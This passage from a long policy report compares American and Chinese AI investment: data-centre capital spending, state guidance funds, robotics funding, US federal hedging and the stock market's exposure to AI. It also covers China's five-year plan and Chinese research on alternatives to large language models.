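| Guidance funds' investment in AI companies, estimate | 2000–2023 | – | $184bn | – | Stanford HAI |
| National AI fund, announced size | January 2025 | – | $8.4bn | – | Hindustan Times |
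| Funding of embodied AI companies | January–June 2026 | – | $13bn | – | Arab News |
| Defence autonomy, drones and contested logistics, requested | fiscal year 2027 | $53.6bn | – | – | DefenseScoop |

A dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure, not zero. "Europe" includes the United Kingdom. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

### Why the numbers mislead

Some of these sums are only promises. Congress decides how much of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion to grant, and most of the money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called this reliance on reconciliation a bet. If the bill fails, most of the increase would be lost, and the table would overstate American military spending on autonomy many times over.

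Corporate announcements can be just as imprecise. When OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX launched the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, they planned to invest "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029, and headlines used the larger figure. Companies' annual spending forecasts are more reliable, but they also change. In 2026 Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, while Microsoft lowered its from $175 billion to $170 billion and Tesla from about $25 billion to about $20 billion.

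Alibaba's spending shows that an announced figure can also be too low. The company promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, then spent over 118 billion yuan in two quarters of 2026, a pace that would use up the full sum in about 19 months. In September it unveiled plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). But in November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in governments' policies on computing power might lead it to reduce its long-term plans (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Anyone comparing the two countries by their announced plans would have had to raise the Chinese figure and then, perhaps, lower it within a year.

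Totals that cover many years can also mislead. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg calculation summarised in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion for purchases. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years and have not yet begun. An earlier Wall Street Journal analysis, reported in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, found about $3 trillion in commitments at nine companies, which had reported about $600 billion of capital spending over the previous twelve months. Comparing the $3 trillion with one year of Chinese spending would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap.

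The same error can favour China. Its $184 billion of guidance-fund investment covers 24 years, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private investment for 2025 lowers the American lead from 23 to one to about 14 to one. The lead is smaller in cumulative terms. Between 2013 and 2025 private investors put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones. Adding all the guidance-fund money to the Chinese total and all the public contracts and grants to the American total lowers the ratio to about 2.5 to one.

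Neither result is right. The first probably understates recent Chinese state money, because most guidance funds date from the 2010s. The second compares periods of different lengths and treats a government's purchase of AI services as if it were a stake in a company. It may also count some money twice, because a guidance fund usually combines government money with money from state-owned companies, banks and private investors, and can invest in a start-up alongside venture capitalists. For example, a city might put 20 million yuan into a fund, other investors might add 80 million, and the fund might buy 100 million yuan of shares in a robot maker. A researcher who records this as 100 million of state money and 100 million of private investment has doubled the real total, of which the city contributed only a fifth.

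Moody's notes that a megawatt of data-centre capacity also costs less to build in China, partly because land and construction are cheaper. Imported chips are not cheaper there, so only the rest of the spending should be adjusted. If chips make up 60% of an American data centre's cost and everything else costs half as much in China, a data centre that costs $100 million in the United States would cost $80 million in China. On those assumptions, $150 billion of Chinese capital spending would buy what $188 billion buys in the United States, and the American companies would still be spending about four times as much.

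Purchasing power matters more for robots and for research where most of the money goes to engineers' salaries, because local wages and parts make up more of the cost. The choice of exchange rate can also change a figure. The 93.5 billion yuan for embodied AI is $13 billion at the rate Reuters used, but $14 billion at the rate IT之家 used in October.

Some of the money also returns to the company that provided it, so statistics can count it more than once. Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips for AI, is providing up to $105 billion in financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to Kiplinger's *The Risks of an AI Bubble*. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which pays the money to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The companies' books then show $10 billion each of private investment, computing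 costs, capital spending and chip sales, although the money bought only one set of chips.

When a supplier invests in an AI laboratory that buys its chips, the chips and the capital spending are real, but the laboratory appears to have more independent backers than it does. An outside investor who puts in $10 billion has weighed the laboratory's prospects against other uses of the money, while a supplier also wants to sell its products. If AI disappoints, the supplier loses both its investment and its customer. Adding up the investments doesn't show that the supplier's two risks are highly correlated.

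Spending totals for "AI" often include other things. In December 2025 forecasters expected about 75% of the big five American companies' capital spending to go to AI infrastructure and the rest to traditional cloud computing, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said only that "most" of its $220 billion would go to AI, according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. The $3 trillion of commitments includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Chinese totals have the same problem. In March 2025 Beijing announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI "and other cutting-edge technologies", which could include a good deal of biotechnology or quantum computing.

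Military spending is even harder to label. The Pentagon's request for a single year of drones and autonomy is more than two and a half times the total of American public contracts and grants for AI that Stanford HAI found over twelve years. The military is probably about to change its priorities completely, but much of the request probably also pays for airframes, batteries and supply vehicles that the AI count would leave out.

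The total also depends on which companies are counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez's $828 billion covers five American companies, including SpaceX but not Oracle. In May TrendForce forecast almost the same sum, about $830 billion, for nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms but not SpaceX. The similar totals therefore don't confirm each other. In China the most important choice is whether to include ByteDance. It is not listed on a stock exchange and does not publish quarterly accounts, but its plan to spend up to $70 billion would be close to half of Moody's whole Chinese forecast.

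These corrections narrow the gap in some places and widen it in others, but no plausible combination closes it for AI as a whole. The capital-spending comparison deserves the most weight because it covers the companies that build most of the computing power in both countries, and readers can check much of it against quarterly accounts. Comparing only private investment overstates the American lead, because much Chinese AI work takes place inside large companies or with state money.

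### Which technical paths receive the money

Data centres take by far the largest share. If three-quarters of the $828 billion planned for 2026 goes to AI infrastructure, that is about $620 billion. The largest category of private investment in AI companies also includes infrastructure, along with models, research and governance. It received $143.2 billion of the $344.7 billion invested worldwide in 2025. The next largest category, data management and processing, received $31.6 billion.

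The chips in a data centre can also train a world model, run a robot simulator or serve ordinary cloud customers, however, so building one is not purely a bet on language models. Much of the capacity goes to running existing models for users, which is more a matter of diffusion than of advancing the frontier. Running models already brings in well over half of the AI revenue of Amazon's cloud business, Jassy said in October. OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 was about $16.3 billion, split roughly equally between research and development and running its models. Capital spending is therefore a better measure of a country's reliance on computing power than of its faith in any one method.

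A closer measure of the bet on language models is the share of private AI investment that goes to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other content. In 2025 that share was 57% in the United States, 15% in Europe and 12% in China. The Chinese sum was just $1.5 billion, so these figures alone would suggest that Chinese investors had almost ignored language models.

Investment figures leave out much of what Chinese companies such as Alibaba spend on developing AI in-house. Alibaba's AI laboratory and applications division, which develops the Qwen models, lost 10.5 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion, between July and September 2026. That is more than investors put into all of China's generative AI companies in 2025. American companies also develop models in-house, but investment figures capture a larger part of the American effort because independent laboratories such as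 OpenAI and Anthropic raise so much from investors.

China's government funds data centres as well as alternatives. The data centres receive a major part of its investment, according to the Wall Street Journal, but tend to be smaller than the American ones that train the most advanced models.

Spending on chips is hard to separate from spending on data centres because most of it is inside the same capital budgets. Stanford HAI's count of AI investment for 2025 includes only $4.4 billion for semiconductor companies, which is a poor measure of the chip industry as a whole. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported from unnamed sources that ByteDance raised its 2026 capital budget by at least 25% in May and set aside a proportionally larger part of it for Chinese AI chips, partly to reduce geopolitical risk. That is a hedge between suppliers, but the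 company has not published its size. Alibaba both buys chips and designs its own, and its quarterly total of 50.5 billion yuan is not broken down between the two.

Companies that make robots, self-driving vehicles and drones attracted 5% of private AI investment worldwide in 2025. Robotics companies received $7.8 billion, makers of self-driving vehicles $7.9 billion and drone companies $1.4 billion. These figures exclude large companies' spending on their own robot programmes. Tesla, for example, is developing a humanoid robot, but its $20 billion capital budget also pays for car factories, so the budget doesn't show how much Tesla spends on the robot.

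Money for robots can still be roughly compared with money for data centres. ITjuzi's figures imply that Chinese embodied AI companies raised about $2.6 billion in the first half of 2025, about 8% of half a year's capital spending by the leading Chinese technology companies. In the first half of 2026 the equivalent share was between 16% and 19%. For the United States, only an upper limit is available. Total worldwide investment in robotics, self-driving and drone companies in 2025, including American firms, was less than 5% of the $380 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects that year.

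By this measure, China spreads its money more evenly between computing power and machines, and its spread widened quickly in 2026. One weakness of the measure is that start-ups may take several years to spend what they raise, while capital spending is money already paid out. Another is that a funding boom in one half-year can reverse. According to the same Reuters report, Chinese regulators worry about overcrowding and inflated valuations, and this is making it harder for robot companies to go public.

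The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request is almost seven times what robotics companies worldwide raised from private investors in 2025. If Congress granted most of it, the American government would do much of the spending on machines that American investors have not done. Otherwise, American spending would remain heavily weighted towards data centres.

The $13 billion of Chinese money for robots is also a less independent hedge than the total suggests, because part of it depends on the same chips and the same kind of models as the AI path it might replace. Investors increasingly favour companies that build the robot's "brain", and developers in that field told Reuters that a shortage of advanced chips will become a serious problem as robots grow more capable. The founder of Unitree, one of the largest makers of humanoid robots, said his company had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 on its machines with encouraging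 results.

Patents also give some indication of how closely work on AI and work on robots are linked. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) separates patents on core AI, on traditional robots and on robots with AI built in. In China, patenting in core AI and in AI-enhanced robots moved together over the long run, and universities and public bodies contributed substantially. The connection was weaker in the United States. The data end in 2019, before ChatGPT, and a patent costs far less than a data centre, so they cannot show where money goes now. But they suggest that China's interest in combining AI with robots is older than the current funding boom.

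The standard figures show almost none of the spending on world models, brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to scaling. Stanford HAI divides private investment into 25 fields, including legal technology and entertainment, but none is an alternative method of building advanced AI. The closest is quantum computing, at $3.1 billion, which is a different kind of computer rather than a different theory of intelligence. Money for the alternative methods is mixed into the $143.2 billion category or into company research budgets. Capital spending figures leave out most of it, because a small team testing a new method spends mainly on salaries.

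This gap makes it harder to judge whether the United States hedges. Early trials can be cheap, so a real hedge may take only a tiny share of a country's spending. One per cent of the $828 billion would be $8.3 billion, about the size of China's national AI fund. The published totals would look the same whether American companies were spending that much on other methods or a tenth as much.

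## How concentrated is the American bet on large AI models?

American companies and investors have put far more money into computing-heavy AI than into any alternative, but U.S. economic growth depends on that investment less than the best-known figures imply. The federal government hedges mainly against losing supplies and falling behind in other technologies. It does less to prepare in case today's AI methods are the wrong ones.

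In November 2025, Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the American economy was "increasingly a highly leveraged bet on deep learning". A leveraged bet is made with borrowed money, which magnifies both gains and losses. Ball thinks the bet is a very good one. He attributes most of it to AI companies, cloud companies and banks, and thinks the Trump administration has added to it only slightly.

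### Why private money converges on one path

Many leaders of American AI companies believe that computing power matters more to progress than data or clever design, an idea Ball calls the "bitter lesson". The name comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods able to use more computing power had repeatedly outperformed methods built on human expertise.

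A company that holds this belief knows what to buy, and it can use the predictability of scaling laws to persuade investors, which a team with an untried method cannot do. High valuations then make it easier to raise more money. CSIS notes that American capital markets let companies such as OpenAI reach high valuations on limited revenue, and warns that the money can flow out just as easily.

Data centres can make the bet look safer than it is. Their chips have other uses, so a lender can expect them to keep some value if language models fall short. But the chips would keep much less value if the method that succeeded instead needed few of them. Companies that own data centres therefore have a reason to prefer research that needs many chips.

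Federal decisions raise the value of the same companies. In mid-2025 President Trump exempted AI hardware from his global tariffs. It now enters the country almost entirely tariff-free, according to *The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade* (Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson, 2026). Trump has also cited the investment boom as a reason to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules, according to the news site Mugglehead.

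Investors seem to count on this support. In the week of the November 2026 midterm elections, technology shares in the S&P 500 index of large American companies had their biggest one-day fall in over six years. CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026) reports that investors feared Democratic victories would slow spending on data centres. But the shares had already been falling for weeks, so the election was not the only cause.

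### How much growth depends on AI investment

Excluding investment in information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, according to CSIS. Mugglehead reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in that period to the same two categories.

These figures exaggerate the dependence because they ignore imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract foreign goods. According to ColoradoBiz, if a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, GDP mostly records the $500 difference. Similarly, when an American company spends $100 million on foreign-made servers, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP does not change. Leaving out the investment but still subtracting the imports makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was.

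Other estimates for 2025 are lower. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put AI's share of growth at 39% for the third quarter.

The most transparent method for early 2026 comes from Federal Reserve staff. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions to growth of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI added about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, which is about a third of the total. Without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports, the share would be more than half. The categories also include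 some software and power facilities that have nothing to do with AI.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in three years. The Russian newspaper Kommersant published an estimate that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off that growth. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software added about as much as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The direct effect was therefore close to zero, leaving aside the construction of data centres and power stations. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, still credits AI investment with about 1.3 points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

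Estimates that subtract imports are the better guide to what GDP would lose directly if companies cancelled their server orders, because imports would fall too. For 2026, these estimates range from almost nothing to about a third of GDP growth. Estimates that ignore imports are still useful for showing where companies invest, and that investment is heavily concentrated. Pantheon found that in the last quarter of 2025, investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61% while investment in other equipment fell by 17%.

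AI may be displacing some of those other investments. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers, and that spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since early 2025. High interest rates explain part of the weakness in construction. If AI is also drawing workers and money away from other projects, some of them would move elsewhere if the boom ended, which would soften the blow.

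### How much of the stock market depends on AI

The economy is probably more exposed through share prices, because richer households spend more when their shares rise. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimated in August that if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, GDP growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause this.

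In October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value (Bianco, 2026, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*). Among the earlier booms Bianco compares, only the railways had a larger share, once making up 63% of the American market. His list includes eight electricity and other utility companies at their full value, although they also serve homes and ordinary businesses.

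A narrower measure, the six largest technology companies' share of the S&P 500, has barely changed. It was 30.8% in early November, compared with 30.2% two years earlier, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026).

Anyone who buys an S&P 500 index fund now puts almost half the money into AI-related companies. Bianco warns that owning many companies does not mean owning many themes. He also finds that the correlation between the AI half of the index and the rest has turned slightly negative over the past year, so the other half has recently worked as a hedge. It may not do so in a crash, when frightened investors often sell everything.

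Technology shares look less speculative since their prices fell. In October 2025 they traded at more than 32 times the earnings analysts expected over the following year. By early November 2026 the ratio was 17.1, slightly below that of the whole index. But some of those expected earnings come from other companies' spending on data centres. If that spending stopped, earnings and share prices would fall.

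### What the federal government does to hedge

Federal programmes guard against several different failures, and some of them would suffer in the same downturn as the AI companies.

| Federal effort | Failure it would soften | Would it suffer if demand for AI collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| University research in computing and engineering | Today's AI methods prove to be the wrong ones | Little |
| Support for making robots | Machines matter more than models | Partly, because many robots use the same models and chips |
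| Chip factories and the stake in Intel | Foreign chips stop arriving | Yes, because AI is a large source of demand |
| Energy and batteries | Power or minerals run short | Partly, because they have many other customers |
| Quantum computing and biotechnology | A rival gains more from another technology | Little |

The National Science Foundation funds university research outside medicine, including work on AI that companies have no reason to finance. Its research account was about $7.2 billion in both fiscal years 2024 and 2026, less than 1% of what five American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

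Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that within that account, NSF's directorate for technology and partnerships, which must give a large part of its money to small businesses, grew by 46%, while the six older research directorates lost 16%. Engineering, which supports robotics research, lost 17%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did, including computer science. Only about a third of the money they lost went to the technology directorate.

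The government has been more willing to fund the use of AI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, while the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Using AI to study materials or diseases may be an excellent investment, but it does not hedge against the AI failing.

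Congress has resisted the deepest cuts. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate budget-writers want a modest increase for NSF in 2027 and that the House does not. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and the final budgets are still unsettled.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, is one of the largest federal investments outside AI, at $47.5 billion a year. The administration proposed a 41% cut for 2026, and Congress refused. But an approved budget may not be enough. NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026) found that by early July the agency was committing money 42 days behind its usual pace, and had committed only about half its budget with three-quarters of the fiscal year gone. Some scientists had abandoned experiments that could not wait.

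**Robotics.** The United States invented the industrial robot but still had no national robotics strategy in June 2026, when ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026) called for one. ITIF, a Washington think tank, puts the U.S. share of world robot exports at 5.4%. That month, senators introduced a bill to create a commission to study the industry and recommend policies. A privately run commission, which SCSP (2026) launched in March with two senators as co-chairs, published an interim report in October. The report proposed incentives for companies to automate and called for government agencies to become early customers.

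The government has moved faster to restrict imports. Since 28 July the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new models of foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, which keeps them off the American market unless the Pentagon approves an exception. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where a robot is made, so it also covers robots that American companies make abroad.

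On 28 October Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It imposes no tariffs yet but orders trade negotiations, with a progress report due around 26 April 2027. It also lists a programme to encourage American production as a possible later step.

Import limits may protect future American robot makers, but they don't directly add to robot production. Factory owners who want to try a cheap Chinese humanoid now have fewer models to choose from, so Americans could gain experience with the technology more slowly. The government also supports manufacturing directly, on a smaller scale. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) lists Pentagon loans for making robots and machinery, government-guaranteed loans to investment funds, and technical help for small manufacturers. If Congress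 grants it, the Pentagon's request for drones and autonomy would provide most of the new public money for machines.

**Chips and Intel.** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 supports domestic chip manufacturing, which makes the United States less vulnerable to losing supplies from Asia. The federal government has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. CSIS sees this as a sign that Washington prefers to pick winning firms, whereas China often supports a whole sector and lets its companies compete. The stake is a hedge against losing foreign suppliers, but also a bet on one company. Neither the act nor the stake offers much protection against a fall in demand for AI chips.

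**Energy, quantum computing and biotechnology.** Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, argues that the United States needs strength in computing (including quantum computing), biotechnology and clean energy together, because progress in each supports the others. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 supported clean energy, and both the Biden and second Trump administrations invested in processing the rare-earth minerals used in motor magnets. Sullivan helped make the Biden administration's policy, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he considers it incomplete and wants federal research funding restored to the high levels of the 1960s.

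These programmes spread public money across technologies without a common plan. The National Academies point out that the United States publishes a strategy for advanced manufacturing but has no industrial strategy.

### Are general models already a broad bet?

Defenders of concentration can reply that the money is less concentrated than it looks. Ball's claim concerns deep learning, which world models, self-driving cars and many robots rely on as well as language models, so a country could bet heavily on it and still follow several of the technical paths. Money spent on a general model also has wider effects than money spent on a better robot hand. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, argues that AI could start a "robotics renaissance", and the same models can help a chemist search for a new material or an intelligence officer read intercepted messages.

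Experiments consistently find that AI tools make people more productive at individual tasks, but Soto and colleagues saw little sign by July 2026 that these gains had raised productivity across the economy. Surveys suggested that many companies used AI only lightly. Soto and colleagues add that earlier general-purpose technologies also took years to affect productivity statistics, so the absence of a clear rise is weak evidence against the bet.

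General AI models have many uses, but those uses share a risk. If the models stopped improving, American robotics, science and defence would all lose the improvements they were counting on. The existing models would still work, so investors could lose a great deal of money while the country kept a useful technology.

General models also cannot supply the machines they are meant to control. Ball thinks American robots may be smarter than Chinese ones but that China makes better motors, batteries and other parts. American companies installed about 38,400 industrial robots in 2025 and Chinese companies 354,200, according to Báo Mới's *Phát triển ngành robot* (2026). Ball supports the main bet on large models but recommends hedging it. He would put robotics near the top of the list for investment that the government obtains through trade deals, and data centres near the bottom because they already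 have ample money.

### How independent are the competing laboratories?

Several American companies compete to develop frontier models, using different training data, techniques and products. Because their models and chips are similar, this competition protects the country if one company fails, but not if the method they share does.

The companies also compete for the same researchers and investors. When technology shares fell in November, potential investors began to doubt whether the AI company Anthropic could go public that month, CNA reported. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November, but the market-wide fall had threatened its plans even though its own models had not failed.

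A rough calculation shows how much these shared risks matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the common method can deliver some major advance, and that if it can, each laboratory independently has a 50% chance of achieving it. Five laboratories then give the country a 77.5% chance of success. A sixth would add 1.25 points, and no number of similar laboratories could raise the total above 80%. Adding instead a project that uses an unrelated method and has a 20% chance of working would add 4.5 points. Such a project would add more than the sixth laboratory if its chance of success were above about 5.6%.

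The big laboratories may already fund such projects, but Dasgupta and Maskin found that competing firms have too little reason to choose unusual methods. Public money could fill the gap, but the NSF's computer science and engineering directorates, two of the most likely sources, have smaller budgets than in 2024.

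## How does China spread its bets?

China's governments support large language models, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI at the same time, and they press companies and public services to use existing AI. Officials openly describe this spread but publish no budget for each path, which makes it hard to measure. Leading Chinese companies, meanwhile, compete to build the best language models, and some of their founders name AGI as the goal.

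### What the official plans support

Chinese planners also promote brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain through electrodes and could, for example, let a paralysed patient move a cursor. In the national plan their uses are medical, such as diagnosis and rehabilitation. Under a strategy called "one body, two wings", income from treatments pays for brain research, which Hannas and colleagues describe as aimed at advanced AI and at enhancing human thinking.

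The "AI+" campaign has the more practical aim of putting AI to work across the economy. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, trace it to the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities to the legislature. Planners want AI to forecast the output of wind and solar farms, help teachers and support diagnosis in local clinics. China has not clearly overtaken the United States in everyday use of AI. CSIS cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States, although a McKinsey survey in March 2025 found almost equal use in the two countries.

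The policy record for the other paths starts with Beijing's city government. Hannas and colleagues compiled the 2023 and 2025 entries in the table below. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) covered the 2026 work report. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is an English translation of the final plan, which the legislature passed on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

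| Date | Document or meeting | What officials added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Beijing city measures on general AI | Four items on language models, then one on "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI |
| 3 November 2023 | Industry ministry guidance on humanoid robots | Robot "brains" built on large AI models |
| March 2024 | Government Work Report | The AI+ campaign |
| 5 March 2025 | Government Work Report | Embodied AI, for the first time |
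| 23 October 2025 | Plenum (full meeting) of the Communist Party's Central Committee | Embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces among the technologies to speed up |
| January 2026 | Opinions on AI in manufacturing | Use of three to five general-purpose large models across factories |
| 5 March 2026 | Government Work Report | Embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces as "industries of the future" |
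| 12 March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030 | All of these paths, with AI+ as a national programme |

The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, made this count for DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan.

Much of the text is ordinary industrial policy. Planners promise to explore "diverse technology roadmaps" for every industry of the future, including hydrogen and 6G mobile networks, so the phrase is not specific to routes to AGI. They mention brain-inspired general intelligence in one clause of a passage on brain science and brain diseases. In the chapter on AI, they encourage agents, embodied AI and swarms while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They also promise to develop general-purpose language models alongside models for particular industries.

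The provisions on research funding come closer to a method for hedging. Planners promise new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus projects", and they promise original and disruptive work a larger share of the main science grants. They endorse "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same task and officials compare the results. They also intend to revise the list of future industries as they learn more. If officials follow through, these grants could pay for the unusual projects that competing firms neglect in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, warns in the DigiChina collection that the plan is "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

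Readers of the plan also disagree about what "general AI" means. Lu (2026) writes in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. The Chinese term can mean either human-level AI or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, used the term in 2023. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as general-purpose AI a couple of months later. But Hannas and colleagues argue that Chinese writers use the term to mean AGI as English speakers understand it.

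Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out that the five-year plan includes the term for general AI but the 2026 work report leaves it out. She infers that officials regard general AI as a longer-term goal worth exploring. Her reading seems the most reasonable because it doesn't depend on which translation of the term is right.

### Why some Chinese scientists doubt language models

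The phrase "new paths" reflects a scientific disagreement. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks enlarging today's models cannot produce general intelligence. He compares China's work on them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, says language models compute inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. He wants to combine them with known laws of physics. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says language models also lose old knowledge when they learn something new and can't detect their own errors.

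Several prominent critics want to add to language models rather than abandon them. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, one of China's main language-model companies, told interviewers that scaling "still has a long way to go", but he also thinks human-level AI has to act in the world. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names language models, embodied AI and brain emulation as three paths and expects AGI to need all of them. The neuroscientist Pu Muming expects language models to serve as robots' brains.

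Zhu also has a political objection. He wants AI to be driven by values rather than data, and his institute tests whether a system keeps to the values its designers built in. Hannas and colleagues think this appeals to a government that finds large statistical models hard to censor. In the RAND planners' terms, the assumption at risk would be that the party can keep language models within its limits. The difficulty of censorship is a plausible motive for funding alternatives, but Hannas and colleagues infer it largely from Zhu's own arguments, and officials have not given it as their reason.

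Chinese critics of language models also have a stake in the debate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls their case "self-serving". Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, and Zeng Yi, another prominent critic, runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. American executives who sell language models have the opposite interest, so these interests don't show which side is right.

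### What the CSET studies counted

For their January 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues checked the scientists' statements against published research. They looked for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. A search of CSET's database of scholarly literature found 35 papers, and web searches found another 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert then picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese work on the weaknesses that keep language models from reaching general intelligence.

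The 24 papers show that strong institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, Alibaba and Huawei, study these weaknesses, but not that China is betting against language models. The expert chose papers because they addressed the models' problems, so the selection was almost bound to suggest such a bet. Judging by their titles, at least five of the papers improve existing models, for example through better prompts or cheaper fine-tuning, while three concern brain-inspired spiking networks. Zhu is an author of six of the 24. The study has no American comparison group, and Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that scientists elsewhere make similar criticisms.

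The December 2025 study counted papers with "embodied AI" or an equivalent English or Chinese phrase in the title or abstract. It covered January 2022 to September 2025 and included any paper with at least one author at an institution in China. The number rose briefly in early 2023, began climbing steadily the following quarter and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua had the most papers (43), followed by Peking University (26) and Zhejiang University (17). Nine of the top 12 institutions were in Beijing or Shanghai.

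Tsinghua's total averages less than one paper a month, so the count suggests a young field more than a national mobilisation. Some of the growth may be relabelling. The jump came just after the premier first named embodied AI in his work report, which gave robotics researchers applying for grants a good reason to use the phrase. The search would also miss robotics papers that don't use it. China Unicom, a state telecoms operator, is the only company among the 25 institutions with the most papers, so the count is a poor measure of what robot makers are doing.

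Neither study shows how much money goes to each path, and the number of papers is a particularly poor guide to spending. A small group of theorists can write a dozen papers on spiking networks for far less than the cost of one large training run. A government could therefore spend 95% of its AI money on computing centres for language models while the other 5% produced most of the papers. Announced programmes don't show the split either. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years for areas ranging from chips and data to robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk could not establish how the bank would divide the money.

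Hannas and colleagues also found it hard to tell how well Chinese robots carry skills learned in simulation into the real world. They don't know whether embodied research will bring AGI closer or only produce more useful robots.

### Deliberate hedge, scarce chips or local rivalry?

Chinese officials may be hedging on purpose or making the best of a shortage of advanced chips. The spread of bets may also be unplanned and result from competition between cities and provinces.

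Deliberate hedging means identifying an assumption that might fail and funding paths that don't depend on it. Some officials have identified such an assumption. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science, said that China must "explore the development of GAI [general AI] in multiple ways". Beijing's 2023 measures ordered studies of how neurons connect and encode information, to find new ways of training AI.

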